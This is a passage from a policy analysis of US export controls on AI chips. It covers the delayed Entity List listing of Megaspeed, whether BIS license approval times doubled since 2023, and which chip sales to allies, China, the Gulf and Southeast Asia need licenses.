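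A June 2026 Reuters report is more telling because it concerns companies that officials had already identified. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported that the administration had held off listing more than 100 firms deemed security risks, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Accounts differ on who made that decision. Warren wrote in one passage that BIS had reportedly refused to add the companies, and in another that the Trump administration had blocked BIS from adding them. Rogelberg attributes the decision to Lutnick. Some of the companies may not have met the legal standard for listing.

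Warren also objected that BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it and had suspended the affiliates rule. BIS has since extended that suspension.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters explainer. US officials suspect that it helped move advanced Nvidia chips into China. The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of them to China over two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China has denied that the company helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips.

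The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on November 17, gives the official account of the case. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

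BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed may have limited the harm from that delay, but one company's "no sell" list does not legally prevent other suppliers from selling the same chips. It is unclear how many chips, if any, Megaspeed obtained after June 2025.

### "Commerce has the pen"

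Bessent told CNBC on November 13 that the Treasury, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted "for months" to have Megaspeed listed. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, and referred questions about the delay to the Commerce Department.

Formally, Commerce cannot block a listing alone, because the interagency committee that maintains the list can add a company by majority vote. The Trade Representative has no vote. If the Treasury took part, the departments Bessent named had three of the five votes. If it did not, State and Defense would also have needed Energy's support.

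It is unclear whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November. Warren had asked in July whether the committee was meeting regularly. Bessent's remark suggests that Commerce could delay a listing without winning a vote, because BIS drafts and publishes the rule that puts a listing into effect.

Bessent had pressed Lutnick on the matter in the White House Situation Room the week before, and Lutnick did not immediately commit to act, according to two people cited by CNN in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). Commerce denied there had been a confrontation. Bessent declined to discuss the meeting.

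Newsday's *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Bessent also said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. But in January BIS had opened the way for sales to China of the more capable H200, the H100's successor. Bessent either misspoke or was describing a policy other than the one BIS had published.

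### Commerce's reply

Several days before Bessent's interview, a Commerce spokesperson responded to a New York Times report on how the department had handled the Megaspeed investigation. The spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), from Public Trust Tracker, a website that logs allegations involving public officials.

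In that report, an unnamed Commerce official alleged that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025 and said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had permitted the contact. The staff declined a meeting. Hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If this account is right, Nvidia had unusual access to the head of BIS while the bureau was investigating one of its customers. The account is not evidence, however, that Kessler blocked a listing.

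Unnamed sources also told the Times that Commerce had paused its work at the Justice Department's request later in 2025. This might explain part of the delay, because prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold back while they build a case. But BIS eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open, so the investigation did not rule out a listing.

The government could have explained the delay in the joint statement of November 17. The statement credits Lutnick's department with "excellent work" on the investigation but does not mention the Entity List.

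### The listing and its limits

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List ten days after Bessent's interview. Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place.

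Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors tougher controls, questioned whether the Megaspeed listing would work. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the listing lacks a footnote BIS often uses to specify that a listing covers foreign-made goods containing US technology. The omission could matter a great deal, because Nvidia has its leading chips made in Taiwan. BIS rejected this reading and said it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever it was made. A Commerce official said other rules already covered AI chips shipped abroad.

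The Chinese technology company Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, "erroneous". It said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use "all legal avenues" against the listing. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. That payment does not by itself support the allegation of smuggling, because renting computing power in Malaysia is different from shipping chips to China.

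As of December 1, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed and no related court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker. Singapore has been investigating the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. In late November, Singapore's investigations into Megaspeed and six people linked to the company were still under way.

### Prosecutions do a different job

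The administration's broader defense is that it catches smugglers. The Justice Department says prosecutors under Trump have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Penalties for export violations have also risen sharply, though a few large cases account for much of the increase.

This is good evidence that the government is still trying to enforce chip controls, but it doesn't address the complaint about the Entity List. A prosecutor has to prove a past crime, which can take years and may be impossible if the suspects and records are abroad. BIS can list a company on much less evidence, because of what it might do next. In the Megaspeed case, the government has brought no public charges after two years of investigation, yet BIS was able to list the company on the basis of risk.

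### Too few people or a decision to wait

To list a company, officials have to work out who owns it, find its other names and addresses, share the evidence with the other departments and write the rule. This work takes staff, and BIS lost many experienced people in 2025. That loss may explain part of the fall in additions from 465 in fiscal 2023 to 142 in 2025.

A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for what happened next. BIS made its last additions of 2025 on October 9, during the government shutdown, and by Warren's count it had made no more by late July 2026, over eight months after the government reopened. Officials had reportedly flagged more than 100 companies by June 2026, so at least some of the research had been done. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and listed it within days once political pressure became intense, which no sudden increase in staff can explain.

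The timing fits a decision to avoid provoking China. The additions stopped at about the time of the trade truce between Trump and President Xi Jinping, which also led BIS to suspend the affiliates rule. Lutnick argued to senior White House officials that export restrictions would escalate the trade war, according to a New York Times report cited by Rogelberg. The Times also reported that when officials asked Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Kessler told them that Lutnick had concerns. Canceling the deal would have stopped a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

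Such restraint is defensible. China answered the affiliates rule by limiting access to rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and a long list of new Chinese names could have brought the same response. But Commerce has not defended the Megaspeed delay on these grounds. Its public replies are about procedure and enforcement.

Trump came closer to giving this explanation on November 16, when he said that Lutnick "might have delayed it". He also said that he understood both sides and that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China. His remarks are hard to reconcile with Axios's report that he had approved action against the suspected diversion three times since May and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted. If Axios is right, they were holding back a restriction the president wanted. But if they were following Trump's wishes, Bessent was blaming Commerce for the president's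 own policy. Lutnick has committed to answering senators' questions at the December 17 hearing, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

Some members of Congress want to limit Commerce's ability to delay restrictions. The week before the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required the department to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days and restrict the company in the meantime. In late November, lawmakers from both parties were preparing to attach several export control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense legislation. OpenAI and other leading AI developers supported the bills.

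## Did approval times double?

Official averages show that approval times for US export licenses as a whole have risen by about 60% since 2023, with nearly all of the increase before 2025. That is less than the doubling described in the most repeated claim about US export licensing. Approval times for chips bound for allies may have doubled, but nobody appears to have published the 2023 figure needed to confirm it.

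| Average | Who counted | Licenses covered | Period | Ratio to 38 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS | All goods and destinations | Fiscal 2023 (October 2022–September 2023) | 1.0 |
| 60 days | BIS | All goods and destinations | Calendar 2024 | 1.6 |
| 62 days | BIS | All goods and destinations | Calendar 2025 | 1.6 |
| 76 days | SIA, from its members' data | Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom | January–June 2025 | 2.0 |

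The 38-day average comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and includes review time at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The 2024 and 2025 averages come from the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The SIA's 76-day figure is the only one that is double the 38-day average, but it covers different goods and destinations.

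### The official rise came mostly in 2024

The average approval time for all licenses rose by 24 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2025, and 22 days of that increase came by the end of 2024.

Each side omits one of the three official figures. Warren and the US-China Business Council left out the 2024 figure of 60 days, and the Bureau of Industry and Security left out the 2023 figure of 38 days when it told Congress that approval times had barely changed.

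The yearly averages don't show when in 2024 approvals slowed. If times climbed throughout the year, applications decided in December may have taken well over 60 days, and the new administration would have inherited longer approval times than the 2024 average. The last three months of 2023 fall in neither period.

The two-day rise from 2024 to 2025 is too small to mean much, because official figures for roughly the same period can differ by more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* gives an average of 37 days for that fiscal year. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, put the average for all cases at about 40 days in testimony reported by the South China Morning Post. Thea Kendler, who ran Export Administration, told senators that applications for destinations other than China took 43 days in 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's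 *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. Applications for China took longer than others, so Kendler's figure, which excludes them, should have been below the overall average. The officials probably used different periods or counting rules.

A rise of 22 days is too large to dismiss in this way, and it is also hard to explain by a shift toward slower destinations. Kendler said that applications for China averaged about 90 days in 2022, 47 days more than the others. Nearly half of all applications would have had to move from other destinations to China to add 22 days to the overall average. Goods that are harder to review could also have contributed, but most of the increase was probably a real slowdown.

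### Earlier years

Approval times were already rising before 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* gives the averages for fiscal 2020 and 2021. The 2010 figure comes from Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) statistics described by the Export Law Blog, which reported that licensing times fell steadily from then until 2014. BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gives averages of 44 days for the 86% of applications that BIS referred to other departments and 11 days for the rest, which imply an overall average of about 39 days.

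| Period | Average for all licenses | Applications processed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | about 39 days | – |
| 2010 | 31 days | – |
| Fiscal 2020 | 23 days | 37,895 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 26 days | 41,446 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 37 days | 40,765 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 38 days | 37,943 |
| Calendar 2024 | 60 days | not published |
| Calendar 2025 | 62 days | about 30,500 |

The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on the starting year. The 2025 average is 2.7 times that of fiscal 2020, but 1.6 times that of fiscal 2002. Licenses took more than twice as long on average in 2025 as in either 2020 or 2021.

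Average processing time does not closely track the number of applications. BIS processed almost exactly as many applications in fiscal 2023 as in fiscal 2020 but took 15 days longer on average. In 2025 it processed about a fifth fewer than in 2023 but took 24 days longer on average.

### Chips for allies have no baseline

Neither BIS nor the SIA appears to have published a 2023 average for chip licenses alone, and the average for all licenses is a poor substitute. Half of the applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2023 were for military items that the State Department had once controlled (12,328), firearms and related goods (6,107), or spacecraft and their parts (670).

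Chip licenses may well take longer to process than the average license. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* warns that BIS totals combine low-sensitivity goods, which reviewers can approve quickly, with highly sensitive ones. It mainly discusses approval rates, but the same problem affects processing times. If chip licenses already took longer than average in 2023, using the 38-day figure as a baseline overstates their slowdown.

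The destination matters too, and here the error probably goes the other way. Licenses for allies and partners used to be much faster than the average:

- **Japan:** 13 days in 2019, over 1,881 applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Trade with Japan 2019*. BIS had not denied one since 2015.
- **Taiwan:** 24 days in 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022*.
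- **China:** 76 days in 2021 and about 90 in 2022, by Kendler's account. Estevez gave a figure of about 77.

By this measure, applications to export chips to allies took as long in early 2025 as the average application for China did in 2021, but this again compares chips with all goods. Eight of the ten product codes that BIS approved most often for Japan covered military or space items. Electronic components, the code closest to chips on that list, accounted for only 82 approvals.

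The size of the increase to the SIA's 76 days therefore depends on how long chip licenses for allies took in 2023. If they took 24 days, as the average license for Taiwan did in 2022, the time more than tripled. If they took 38 days, it doubled. In 2025, the SIA's average was 23% above the official average for all licenses. If the gap was the same in 2023, chip licenses for allies took about 47 days that year, and the time increased by about 60%, the same as for licenses in general.

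CSET gives an average processing time of 79 days for fiscal 2022, more than twice the 37 days in BIS's annual report. CSET's figure is so close to Estevez's figure for China that it probably covers China alone. Anyone who took it for the average of all licenses would wrongly conclude that BIS had become faster by 2025.

The Bloomberg story, as reprinted by TTNews, also omits how many licenses are in the SIA's data, whether the 76-day average includes applications that were still pending, and how members measured the time. A company might count from filing, whereas BIS counts from registration.

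The SIA's figure also covers only half a year, and BIS has not published a half-year average to compare with it. If all licenses averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025 and 48 days in the second, with equal numbers of decisions in each, the average for the year would still be 62 days. In that case, licenses for chips going to allies would have taken no longer than those for other goods.

### Undecided applications

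The official averages leave out undecided applications, and a simple example shows how much that can matter. Suppose exporters file 100 applications. BIS decides 90 of them after 40 days each, and the other ten are still pending after 300 days. The published average is 40 days. The average age of all 100, counting the ten at their age so far, is 66 days:

(90 × 40 + 10 × 300) ÷ 100 = 66

Even 66 is too low as an estimate of how long these applications will take in the end, because the ten are still waiting.

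The ten old applications enter the statistics only when BIS decides them. If it decides them the next year, at 350 days each, along with 90 new applications at 40 days each, the published average rises to 71 days, even though BIS handled the new applications as fast as before. The average can therefore rise because BIS is clearing its backlog, and it can stay steady while old applications accumulate undecided.

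BIS froze many applications in 2025, and a frozen application does not count toward the average until BIS decides it. The 62-day average probably includes some applications that BIS froze in the spring and decided later, and their long waits raised it. It leaves out applications that were still pending in December, which kept it lower. Without the dates of individual applications, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

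BIS counts returned applications as processed, so they also affect the average processing time. They made up 4,998 of the 37,943 applications processed in fiscal 2023. Returning more applications early would lower the average without any exporter getting a license sooner. BIS has not published the number of returns for 2025.

The average also excludes time before an exporter applies. An exporter that is unsure how to classify a product can ask BIS for a ruling, and the average response time for these requests rose from 141 days in fiscal 2022 to 201 days in fiscal 2023. Exporters can usually classify their own goods, so many never face this wait. For those that do, the wait can be several times longer than the license review that follows.

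### How many applications were in process

BIS does not regularly publish the number of pending applications, but a standard rule for queues gives an estimate. If applications arrive and leave at a steady rate, the number pending equals the number decided per day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. A bureau that decides 100 applications a day and takes an average of 38 days on each will have about 3,800 pending.

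| | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Decisions per calendar day | 104 | 84 |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |
| Estimated number in process | about 3,950 | about 5,200 |

By this estimate, BIS had about 30% more applications in process in 2025 than in 2023. This fits the exporters' complaint of a larger backlog, but an increase of 1,250 cases is modest for an agency that decided more than 80 a day.

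The estimate assumes a steady flow, which the pause and the shutdown disrupted in 2025. If applications came in faster than BIS decided them, the true number was higher.

Percentages that unnamed people gave Bloomberg imply that the backlog grew by about 4,000 cases in 2025 and that BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024, nearly the same number as in fiscal 2022. If each application took 60 days, about 6,700 would have been pending at any given time in 2024, so roughly 10,700 would have been pending at the end of 2025. At its 2025 pace, BIS would need about four months to decide that many.

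The gap between this rough figure and the steady-flow estimate of 5,200 mainly reflects how little outsiders know. If the higher number is right, many of the delays of 2025 will show up only in the average for 2026.

### What Congress could require

BIS already has most of the data needed to determine whether approval times doubled. It has published reports on licensing for individual countries. *Analysis of U.S. Trade with the United Kingdom, 2022* covers 2,155 applications, and the 2019 report on Japan lists approvals by product code.

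The 2018 act requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report to Congress by December 31 each year on the previous fiscal year, including how long licenses take. A single average appears to satisfy this requirement. The missing report for fiscal 2024 was due on December 31, 2024, before the change of administration, and would probably have shown the slowdown more than a year before the public learned of it.

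A law that Trump signed on August 19, 2025, adds little on this point. The law, listed as Public Law 119-34 in Congress Docket's *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), requires a yearly report to two congressional committees on applications to supply companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign military buyers. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), the report covers only listed companies in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, so it excludes sales to Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom.

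The law requires BIS to give the committees each application's submission date and outcome, but not the date of the decision. The committees could therefore work out how long a pending application had been waiting, but not how long a finished one had taken. Everything except the aggregate statistics is confidential.

The Meeks and Issa bill, H.R. 8289, would go much further by requiring quarterly reports that cover most of the missing figures (U.S. House of Representatives, *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, 2026).

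| Missing figure | What it would help to show | In H.R. 8289? |
|---|---|---|
| Median processing time | Whether a few very long cases raise the average | Yes |
| Applications at each stage, including those on hold | Whether the backlog is growing, and where | Yes |
| Applications pending for at least 90 days, with reasons | How often BIS exceeds the limit without a permitted pause | Yes |
| Average and median by country | Whether licenses for allies are slow | Yes |
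| Average and median by product code | Whether chip licenses are slow | Yes |
| Times for one product in one country | Whether AI chips for Japan are slow | Not clearly |
| The same figures for 2023 | Whether times have doubled | No |

The bill lists breakdowns by country and by product code separately, so BIS could comply without reporting a time for AI chips going to Japan. It would also measure processing time from the day a company applies to the day BIS tells it the decision. That is closer to the wait an exporter experiences, but it would make the new averages slightly longer than the old ones even if nothing else changed.

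The median for decided cases would not help much, because it leaves out pending applications just as the average does. In the example of 100 applications, both are 40 days, and only a count of pending applications would reveal the ten still awaiting a decision.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on April 22, 2026, a week after its introduction, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The full House does not appear to have voted on it since. In June, Meeks filed the text with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to another bill, but there is no public sign that it passed.

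Even if the bill became law, it would not settle whether approval times have doubled since 2023. BIS's first report would cover only the preceding year. The bill also requires GAO to conduct an audit and publish its findings, but the audit too would cover a single year.

Congress could get the 2023 figures more quickly by asking BIS for them. The 2018 act requires BIS to give licensing information on request to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee, as Akin Gump points out. Meeks holds such a position on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Warren on the Senate Banking Committee. Either could ask how long chip licenses for Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took in 2023, although confidentiality rules might limit what they could publish.

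## Were AI chips bound for allies held up?

Most sales of AI chips to Japan or Canada need no US export license, so slow licensing can't have held them up. The belief that licensing delayed these sales came from the Semiconductor Industry Association's 76-day average, which combines many kinds of chip. Licensing matters far more for AI chips going to China and the Gulf states.

### Which sales to Japan and Canada need a license

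In the story TTNews reprinted, an unnamed defender of the bureau said that chips for allies need a license only if they have missile uses or the buyer is blacklisted. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) largely support this claim for AI chips, but it leaves out buyers with Chinese parent companies.

BIS controls AI chips partly by destination. It requires a license for shipments to countries in its groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). China is in all three groups, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are in D:4. Japan and Canada are in none of them.

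A second control applies worldwide and depends on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this rule still applied. An exporter therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Tokyo, but not to supply a Japanese-owned data center there.

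A license for the subsidiary would also be hard to get. Under its January 2026 rule, BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, even for chips it reviews case by case when the buyer is in China. BIS is therefore more likely to approve a sale of Nvidia's H200 to Alibaba in Hangzhou than one to an Alibaba subsidiary in Japan.

The table compares the half-year that the association's average covers with the rules now in force for the most powerful AI chips.

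| Buyer | License needed in early 2025? | License needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Japanese or Canadian company at home | No | Only if its data center provides a lot of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau |
| Chinese-owned company in Japan or Canada | Yes | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Entity List company in any country | Yes | Yes |
| Company in China | Yes | Yes, with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
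| Company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes |
| Company in the UAE | Yes | Not for the government and approved companies |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Only if Chinese-owned or blacklisted | Yes, unless it has a US headquarters or parent |

The association's data probably includes few licenses for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS expects companies to apply less often when it presumes denial, and gave this as the reason its January rule would bring in more applications.

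Some companies may have applied for licenses they didn't need. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a worldwide license requirement for AI chips to the EAR, and the requirement stayed there until November 2026, although BIS did not enforce it. As late as February 2026, the lawyers Yang and Shah (2026) wrote in *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* that the Biden rules "remain in effect". A cautious exporter could have applied for a license to ship to Japan. No public count of such applications exists.

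Exporters also have to find out who ultimately owns a buyer. The 2023 version of the ownership control applied only if the exporter knew about the Chinese parent. Under the May 2026 guidance, not knowing is no defense, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Tracing a buyer's owners can delay a sale to Canada that turns out to need no license, but no BIS average includes that time.

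### What the 76 days could include

Bloomberg's terms for the chips in the association's average, "older-generation" and "cutting-edge", can both include chips that are not AI chips. A new smartphone processor is cutting-edge but is not designed for AI data centers, and an older chip may need a license because it can be used in a missile or a satellite.

Several kinds of license for allied countries could be behind the figure:

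- Chips for missiles, military equipment or spacecraft needed licenses long before BIS wrote its AI chip controls.
- Blacklisted and Chinese-owned companies have offices and factories in allied countries, and sales to them can need a license even for ordinary chips if the buyer is on the Entity List.
- Technology counts as an export too. A US company may need a license to send chip designs or manufacturing know-how to a partner in Japan, even if no chip crosses a border.
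- Chipmaking equipment can need a license for destinations that get the chips themselves freely.

BIS has worldwide controls on some tools for making advanced chips and on the technology for gate-all-around transistors, which are used in high-performance chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes these controls and an exception for countries that have adopted matching ones. The exception removes the license requirement for some allies and items, so similar shipments to different allies can face different rules.

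Bloomberg described the average as covering chips, which would exclude most technology and equipment. But the members that supplied the data include ASML, which sells chipmaking machines rather than chips. Either ASML had little data to contribute, or the average covers more than Bloomberg described.

If BIS takes 76 days to let a US company share a chip design with Japanese engineers, their joint project may fall behind, but a Canadian AI company can still get its Nvidia servers on time.

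The association's figure is reasonable evidence that some semiconductor exports to allies were slow in early 2025, but almost no evidence about AI chips. The association could clear this up by publishing how many licenses it counted under each product code.

### China: few applications and a great many chips

The clearest documented case of AI chips held up at BIS involved China. After BIS tightened its chip controls in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits and sold it to Chinese customers without a license. According to Miller & Chevalier, the administration placed new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips in April 2025. The H20 was among them, and Nvidia was still waiting for licenses that summer.

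The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips is open only to exporters that meet a long list of conditions. Among other things, the exporter must certify or show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the sale will not take factory capacity away from chips for them
- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
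- the buyer screens its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples of the chips before export

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. BIS still presumes denial for chips sent directly to China from other countries.

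Officials have something to check for each condition, and BIS says it will routinely verify the certifications. One H200 application could easily take as much work as dozens of routine ones.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 suggest that a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies on 21 applications, or about 42,000 per application, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for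 More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show that any chips arrived.

AI chips for China hardly affect the official average because there are so few applications. If BIS had handled another 100 applications in 2025 and spent 200 days on each, its average would have risen from 62 days to about 62.5. Waits for AI chips could therefore be very long without noticeably changing the average, and the rise in the average since 2023 must come from other goods.

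These applications could still delay others indirectly. If the specialists who review H200 sales to China also review tools for Japan or components for Britain, they have less time for those exports. BIS has not published how its reviewers divide their time.

### The Gulf: allies that do need licenses

Bloomberg listed the vetting of Nvidia's planned exports to the Middle East among the tasks that had added to the bureau's workload. AI chips for Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed licenses throughout 2025, and BIS has called Gulf states "key military allies" in its annual report. If they count as allies, AI chips for allies did depend on the bureau's approval.

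It is hard to say whether BIS was slow to approve AI chip exports to the Gulf, because neither BIS nor Bloomberg has published an approval time for them. A long review could result from a staff shortage or equally from negotiations over security at a particular data center. The claim that licensing held up AI chips for allies is plausible but unproven for the Gulf, and mostly wrong for Japan and Canada.

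In July 2026, BIS dropped the license requirement for the UAE government and for approved companies. It does not appear to have published a similar rule for Saudi Arabia.

BIS expected about 50 fewer applications a year for the UAE and 100 more under its new China policy. The net increase of about 50 is less than 0.2% of the 2025 total. This count understates the added work, because the new China applications are complicated, while those no longer needed for the Gulf were repeat applications for known buyers.

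### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule could have changed the bureau's workload much more. According to GAO, companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with certain provisions.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier, the first tier would be exempt, the second would have a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, would face a presumption of denial. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were in the first tier, so even the broadest AI chip control BIS has written would have allowed most sales to them without individual licenses.

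The extra work would have come mainly from the second tier, which included most of the world's countries. Exporters that had never needed a license for these destinations would have started applying. BIS would also have had to track the country caps and approve individual data center operators. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists three new license exceptions and a revised approval program for data centers, which would have spared BIS some of these applications. The total is hard to estimate, but the rule would almost certainly have added far more applications than the 2026 changes for China and the UAE.

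On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The announcement that the Diffusion Rule would be rescinded spared BIS many new applications but did not reduce the number it already received. The rule therefore doesn't explain the slow licensing of 2025, except perhaps through the time officials spent preparing and then dropping it.

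BIS may have unintentionally reduced license applications when it stopped enforcing the section of its rules to which the Diffusion Rule had moved the older control on Chinese-owned buyers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some exporters wondered whether that control had lapsed too, and that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere obtained advanced chips. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on May 29, 2026, and BIS issued its guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

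BIS says the control was always in force, but Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about this among themselves. The confusion may also explain why the person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg in April did not mention Chinese-owned buyers. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, although only a little over a year passed between the announcement and the guidance. If exporters did stop applying during the gap, the guidance should have brought in applications that BIS would otherwise have received earlier.

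### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The government announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn it, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

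The withdrawn text is not public, so how it would have affected BIS's workload is uncertain. Even a framework simpler than Biden's could have increased the number of applications, because BIS was not enforcing Biden's rule and so received no applications under it. If the replacement had also dropped some of the older requirements for the Gulf, it could have reduced the total. After the withdrawal, exporters still faced the existing rules and had no clear idea of what would follow.

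### Five more countries and remote access

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 will probably add many applications, because it requires a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these countries to have a higher risk of diversion, which was the concern behind the Megaspeed case. The rule also formally removes the worldwide license requirement, which changes little in practice, and keeps the control on Chinese-owned buyers.

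Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore still equip its data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian or Japanese company doing the same needs one. How much the workload grows will depend largely on how many chips in these countries go to non-American buyers.

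The rule's other main change is to restrict the rental of computing power. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy AI chips could rent them over the internet, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule's license requirement now covers data centers that serve such companies above a set threshold.

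The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing speed that BIS uses in its controls. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling in BIS's new China policy. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading a Chinese customer's computing over several sites. Online stores and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

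This part of the rule could affect ordinary buyers in allied countries. A Japanese-owned data center in Osaka, with no Chinese owners and not on any blacklist, may now need a license for its chips because of its customers. BIS will review these applications case by case, and its officials will have to consider who rents the computing power as well as who buys the chips.

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip is not an AI chip. Some may have to apply for licenses for chips that previously did not need them.

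All of this comes too late to explain any approval time that BIS has published. But it may soon cause a sudden rise in applications, because data centers that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they risk future export restrictions. If BIS takes 62 days to process these applications, its average for 2025, a data center would have to apply by December 17, 2026, to get an answer in time.

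## Which cause explains the delay?

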